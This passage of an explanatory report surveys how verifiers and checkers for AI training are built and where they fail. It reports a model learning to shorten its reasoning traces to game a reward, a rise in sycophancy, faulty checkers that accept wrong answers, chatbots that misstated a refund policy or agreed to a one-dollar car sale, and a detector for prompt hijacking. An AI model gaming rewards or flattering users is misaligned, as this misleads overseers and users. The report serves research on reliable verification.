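| Trained with rewards for each argument as well | 93.7% |
| Same, with up to three proof repairs at test time | 96.5% |

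Most of the improvement came from translating the problem into Lean. Rewarding the separate arguments added about one point, or roughly 16 of the 1,700 problems, which could be chance. Swapping the rewards for the first two arguments cut accuracy to 72.8%, so accuracy depended on which steps training rewarded.

The test problems favoured this method because Chen and colleagues kept a problem only if its Lean translation passed the formal checks, and a true-or-false statement only if Lean had also accepted a proof of the right answer. The system has to write three arguments for every problem and run Lean throughout training. Lean doesn't check the sentences around a proof or whether the translation is faithful. Failing to prove or disprove a statement also doesn't show that the answer is unknown.

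Many kinds of reasoning have no formal checker, so someone would have to train one. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically what a learned step checker could achieve. If a model has a 50% chance of writing each step correctly, it would write 20 correct steps in a row about once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker let it retry each step until one passed, it would need only about 40 single-step attempts. The paper proves that a checker learned from an expert's corrections can also make a weak generator reliable, although the combined system will sometimes give up or make a mistake.

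A learner that must never accept a wrong step may have to reject many correct ones while it learns. Say there are a million candidate checkers, one of which always agrees with the expert. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most about 20 mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of them. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it, and each mistaken rejection may rule out only one candidate. In the worst case, it rejects 999,999 correct steps. In the example Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, a learner allowed one wrong acceptance makes only one mistake in total.

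An expert has to mark the first faulty step in each trace, including traces the model writes in response to the checker, or, if each training problem has only a few correct traces, someone can supply them all. Either way, a person or some other trusted source decides what counts as a correct step, and the checker learns that standard.

Another approach rewards traces that influence the answer, without judging whether the steps are correct. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *CRoS* that some earlier rewards of this kind backfired. When training rewarded traces if cutting them short changed the answer, Gemma-3-4B learned to write about 320 to 350 tokens instead of 1,890, and fewer than a third of its traces explicitly derived the answer. If a trace contains little information, the model has to guess, so cutting the trace anywhere can easily change the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues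 had reported that adding such rewards preserved accuracy, but they used different models and a wider range of tasks.

CRoS shuffles the steps in a trace without changing their wording. If the original answer was correct and shuffling makes it less probable, the trace gets a higher reward. On five kinds of logic problems and games that were not used in training, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when training rewarded only answers and their format. When a planted hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned the hint 34.0% of the time, up from 18.8%.

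A trace can be wrong even if it depends on the order of its steps, and independent facts may be essential whatever order they are listed in. CRoS also calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so it measures how that copy would use the steps. The trained model may use them differently.

The method also had side effects. The model's score for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with suggestions, was 0.22, compared with 0.14 under answer rewards. On a benchmark of questions it should have declined to answer, it declined 64.9% of the time, down from 68.7%. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is also more likely to carry over an answer it should not have written there.

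## Where richer task representations come from

Partial verifiers accept wrong outputs because their specifications leave something out. A fuller specification could fix this, and several groups now use language models to help write one. Whether this works depends on where the added content comes from, because a model that misinterprets a task can write a detailed check of the wrong thing.

### Reading the meaning back out of the text

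In *Towards Computationally Verifiable Semantic Grounding for Language Models*, Alberti, Ganchev and colleagues (2022) wrote down the intended meaning as a set of triples before generating any text. Each triple names two things and a relation between them, such as "Nie Haisheng, birthplace, Zaoyang". One network turned the triples into a sentence. A second network, called a semantic parser, turned the sentence back into triples, and a program compared the two sets.

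The comparison produces an F1 score, which is high only if the parser recovers most of the original triples and adds few others. Alberti and colleagues used the score to choose the best of several sampled sentences and, separately, to adjust the generator over four rounds, with the parser fixed, so that the right triples were easier to recover. On a test set where half the examples came from subject categories absent from training, F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.61 with either method and to 0.65 with both. The sentences stayed about as fluent.

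However, the same parser selected and scored the sentences, so the score could also rise if the generator produced wording that the parser misread in the generator's favour. To check this, Alberti and colleagues had people rate examples where the methods had changed the sentence. By the raters' judgements, F1 rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. The raters judged only triples that the parser had extracted from some version of the sentence, so these scores left out any fact that the parser missed in every version.

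Even human-written sentences scored only 0.84. Raters didn't accept "is from Zaoyang" as a statement of where Nie was born. Another sentence lost marks for implying that Nie was born in Hubei, which wasn't on the list of triples but followed from two that were, one giving Zaoyang as the birthplace and the other placing Zaoyang in Hubei. Comparing a sentence with a list of triples is therefore an imperfect test of its meaning.

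Alberti and colleagues doubt that triples can represent unrestricted text, and it is hard to see how a list of triples could capture an apology or a piece of advice. Their experiment also skipped the most difficult step, since the data set already contained the facts that each sentence should express.

### Labelled answers and reference solutions

People often find it easier to say whether an answer is right than to write down what makes it right. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes how to build a verifier from such judgements. A language model receives sample outputs labelled right or wrong and writes a few small sets of Python checks. A program measures how well each set predicts the labels. The language model then diagnoses some of the errors and writes revised sets, and the cycle repeats 20 times. The final sets contain one to six checks.

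The largest gain came on ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of requests that need several function calls, such as booking a trip. The F1 score of checks written by GPT-5.4 rose from 30.1 to 85.1, on a scale of 0 to 100. These scores appear to come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search, which would inflate them. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the checks to another model's answers to the same problems, the revised checks scored 49.7, no better than the original ones. Checks written by Gemini 3.1 Pro transferred much better, and their score on the other model's answers rose from 23.7 to 74.3.

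Some of the checks depend on wording that happens to accompany wrong answers. One mathematics check rejects a solution that uses the word "try" 12 times or more, and one programming check looks for words such as "maybe" and "probably". Another mathematics check compares the final answer with a "reference answer". That reference must come from an answer key or a language model's own attempt at the problem, so the check adds little to what the key or the model already provides.

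The checks can still be useful. GPT-4.1 improved on all four benchmarks when it could run them on a draft, with gains ranging from 1.6 points on ComplexFuncBench to 17 points on a test of following instructions. Most often the checks covered format and structure, and a model can easily fix the format errors they find.

A reference solution provides more information than a label because it can produce outputs for new inputs. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reference solutions to train one model to solve programming problems and write tests for them. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if its expected output matches the reference solution's output. In the second, it must also expose a fault in a particular wrong program that the model wrote earlier in training. The researchers begin with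 the easier requirement because an untrained model meets both so rarely that it would learn almost nothing.

The trained model writes 32 programs for a problem and one test for each program, runs every program on every test, and returns the program that passes the most tests. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved.

| How the program was chosen | Before training | After training |
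|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Model's own tests | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| Published tests and the model's own | 46.2% | 54.8% |

Before training, the published tests alone gave 46.0%, so adding the model's own tests made almost no difference. After training, the model's own tests were better than the published tests had been for the untrained model.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of choosing a wrong program when at least one candidate is correct. Let α be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and δ the share that correctly expose whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. With N programs and K tests, the chance is at most

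(N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

provided δ is greater than α. With 32 programs and 32 tests, the bound is below 1 only if δ exceeds α by about 0.46, so it guarantees nothing for weaker tests. With 320 tests, a difference of about 0.15 would be enough. The proof assumes that the tests are independent once the candidate programs are fixed. If the model has misread the problem, many of its tests will be wrong in the same way, and writing more of them won't help.

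Xu and colleagues trained their model only on problems that had at least 50 tests and a submitted solution that passed them all. The trained model no longer needs a reference solution, but it learned what a good test is from problems that people had already specified well.

### Tests backed by a proof

In some fields, theory says how any correct answer must behave, so a test can work without an answer key. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, apply this to mathematical models that a language model writes from a description of a planning problem. Suppose a bakery has to deliver 100 loaves at the lowest cost and has at most 60 kilograms of flour. A program can change the numbers and solve the model again:

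- Raising the flour limit must never make the best plan more expensive. If it does, the constraint probably points the wrong way.
- If every requirement drops to zero, the lowest cost should also be zero.
- If two products play the same part in the problem, swapping all their numbers should leave the best cost unchanged.

Li and Hai prove that a model that uses each number in its stated role passes every such test. They call the tests "sound" because any model that fails one has a fault. In the usual terms for a verifier, though, the tests are complete but not sound, because many wrong models also pass.

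In Li and Hai's experiments, the new tests flagged none of 326 correct models. An earlier method, which flags a model when a large change in a number barely affects the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. It fails on ordinary cases, such as a bakery with far more flour than it needs. Li and Hai then introduced single errors into the models. About 24% of the detectable kinds of error left the best value unchanged, so comparison with an answer key would have missed them. The new tests caught 40% of those.

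They also prove that the tests cannot detect some errors. If a model uses grams instead of kilograms for one quantity, no test that changes a single number can reveal the mistake, though swapping two products' numbers sometimes can. The tests also cannot detect an extra constraint that never takes effect in any tested case, or a doubling of every cost, though the doubling is harmless because the best plan stays the same.

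Missing constraints matter more. If someone has written a correct model of the bakery, a program can confirm that no plan should exist when the flour limit is zero, then flag any model that still yields one. The tests caught all 270 omissions for which a reference model guaranteed such a result. Without a reference model, they caught none, because they then rely on the structure of the model under test, which also lacks the constraint.

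The tests also depend on labels that mark which numbers are limits, requirements or costs, and in practical use a language model assigns these labels from the problem description. On one benchmark, the tests flagged 155 models that had produced the correct value. A review by a language model, with human audits, found that 77% of these flags came from mistakes in reading the description, such as labelling an amount per unit as a total requirement. The proofs were correct throughout, but they relied on the language model's labels. Skipping tests where the label conflicted with the model's own use of the number cut the 155 flags to 13, but also reduced the share of wrong models caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

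### Testing the verifier itself

Developers can also test a check before using it for training. In *UI-Mate*, the Tencent Hy Frontier Team (2026) builds practice tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each task comes with a starting state, an example of the finished state and a program that inspects the result. The program must reject the starting state and accept the finished one.

Suppose the task is to export a report as a PDF, and the program checks only that a file called report.pdf exists. This check meets both conditions, but it would also accept a blank file. The Tencent team recognises that the example and the check can share a "semantic blind spot", so it adds two kinds of trial. The first changes a finished state into a plausible mistake, such as a PDF of the wrong document, which the check must reject. The second reaches the goal in a different legitimate way, which the check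 must accept. The team then repairs the task or its check when real attempts by agents reveal further faults. The trained agent scored 77.0% on a standard benchmark, but that score reflects the whole training process, so we can't tell from it how much these trials contributed.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) focuses on faults in the checking code. It runs deliberately faulty checkers and stricter versions of them on a large set of mostly wrong answers. One faulty mathematics checker accepts an answer if the first number in the response is right. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong function calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the stricter versions accepted none. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics figure to 23%, and also comparing numbers more precisely reduced it to zero.

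Such faults are easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 trials, a search that used only the mathematics checker's verdicts found, within two attempts, a wrong answer that the checker accepted. But Ray planted the bugs, drew the answers from a fixed set of templates and trained no language model, so the figures don't show how common these faults are or how quickly a real model would exploit them.

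Ray also tested a widely available checker, math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct value in passing but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on whether the task required a marked final answer.

### When the checker shares the mistake

If a language model misreads a request such as "remove duplicates" and writes both the program and its tests, the tests will repeat the misreading and the program will pass. Another language model may well misread the request in the same way. *Grading the Graders* treats another model's answer as external but not independent, because the two models' errors can have the same source.

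The methods described so far avoid this circle to the extent that they bring in something the generator didn't produce:

| Source | What the method adds | What still has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Alberti and colleagues | A comparison of text with triples | The triples and the parser |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Python checks | The labels on sample outputs |
| Xu and colleagues | Test cases | The reference solutions used in training |
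| Li and Hai | Tests based on optimisation theory | The role assigned to each number |
| *UI-Mate* | Programs that inspect the finished state | The instruction and the trial cases |
| Ray | Wrong answers that expose bugs | The stricter checker |

Moving the problem in this way often makes it smaller. A person can confirm that 60 is a limit and 100 a requirement much faster than they could rebuild the bakery's model, and one reference solution can determine the expected output of thousands of tests.

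*Grading the Graders* traces every verifier failure in its case studies to the "anchor", the source of the verifier's standard, rather than to the "judge", the part that applies the standard. In one study, a mathematics checker passed all 42 of its own calibration tests but still failed to protect the final answer, because a language model had given it the wrong subproblems to check or had altered the answer after the last check.

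Li and Hai's false alarms fit this claim well, since the tests were provably correct and the labels were wrong. Ray's faulty checkers don't fit it, because their stored answers were right and the error was in the code that compared those answers with the responses.

One case study in *Grading the Graders* is also hard to reconcile with the claim. A detector compared a model's replies with a record of its normal replies to find out whether someone had hijacked the model with hidden instructions. After switching to a better method of comparing texts, the detector caught 75% of the weaker attacks without raising more false alarms. The record of normal replies was still the standard, so the improvement came from the judging. If the comparison method counted as part of the anchor, almost any failure would be an anchor failure by definition. The evidence is thin because the studies used one family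 of models and the author decided some of the disputed cases.

The defensible part of the claim is that accurate judging can't make up for a wrong standard. A verifier can also misapply a correct standard, so both the standard and how accurately the verifier applies it need testing.

### Where the checking can stop

If every verifier needed another verifier, nobody could rely on one. In practice, the chain stops at something people accept without a further check. *Grading the Graders* gives the kernel of a proof assistant and the defined units of measurement as examples. It relies on a person to choose what to check.

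Human approval is the natural final check on what somebody wanted, but it can't settle every question. *Grading the Graders* distinguishes a record that a user authorised an action from evidence that the action took place or that an answer is true. A traveller may approve a booking that then fails, or approve the wrong date. Reviewers also miss errors. In the paper's medical study, a simple rule about missing test results flagged an overconfident diagnosis that a human reviewer had marked as correct.

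Measurement avoids some of these weaknesses. The same paper describes a program that checks images before printing by comparing their size, resolution and colour format with the printer's requirements. The program doesn't use a language model, and the designer's mistaken beliefs can't affect its measurements. But somebody had to decide that these properties matter, and a person still has to judge whether the image looks good.

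Consequences can reveal requirements that nobody thought to write down. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) cites an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund policy, which the airline then had to honour, and a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a recent model for one dollar. For the car dealer, the paper suggests setting a minimum price, which is an easy rule to write after the mistake has happened. Waiting for consequences is a poor way to find the rules for a medical treatment, and a bad result doesn't always show which decision caused it.

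### Tasks nobody can specify in advance

Stoica and colleagues distinguish between describing what a task should achieve and describing how to verify the result. They give "solve x³ − x = 0" as an example of a task that is clear in both respects, because anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. But substitution can't show whether any solutions are missing.

Stoica and colleagues put the question "Will AGI happen by 2027?" at the other extreme. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and they see no clear way to evaluate how good an answer is. Many everyday requests fall between the two extremes. Stoica and colleagues call writing an email inherently ambiguous, and note that people usually have to judge the output of question-answering and customer-support systems because the request leaves out essential context.

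Sometimes the missing context is easy to get. If a user asks how long it takes to travel from Venice to Paris, a system could answer for Italy and France when the user meant to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. Stoica and colleagues suggest the system either ask which cities and form of transport the user means, or state its assumptions so the user can correct them.

Other requirements are easier to show than to describe. Office work depends on templates, file names and habits that people rarely include in instructions. On 33 office tasks, *UI-Mate*'s agent fully succeeded 17.2% of the time with instructions alone and 35.4% when it also had one demonstration. The demonstrations came from another agent's successful attempts at the same tasks, so the result shows that a worked procedure helps, but not that an agent can learn a particular person's habits by watching.

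Someone who asks for an email or a design may not know all their requirements until they see a draft. They might ask for a short, friendly message and realise only when they read it that it should also mention a missed deadline. No verifier could have checked for that beforehand, because the requirement became part of the task only when they read the draft.
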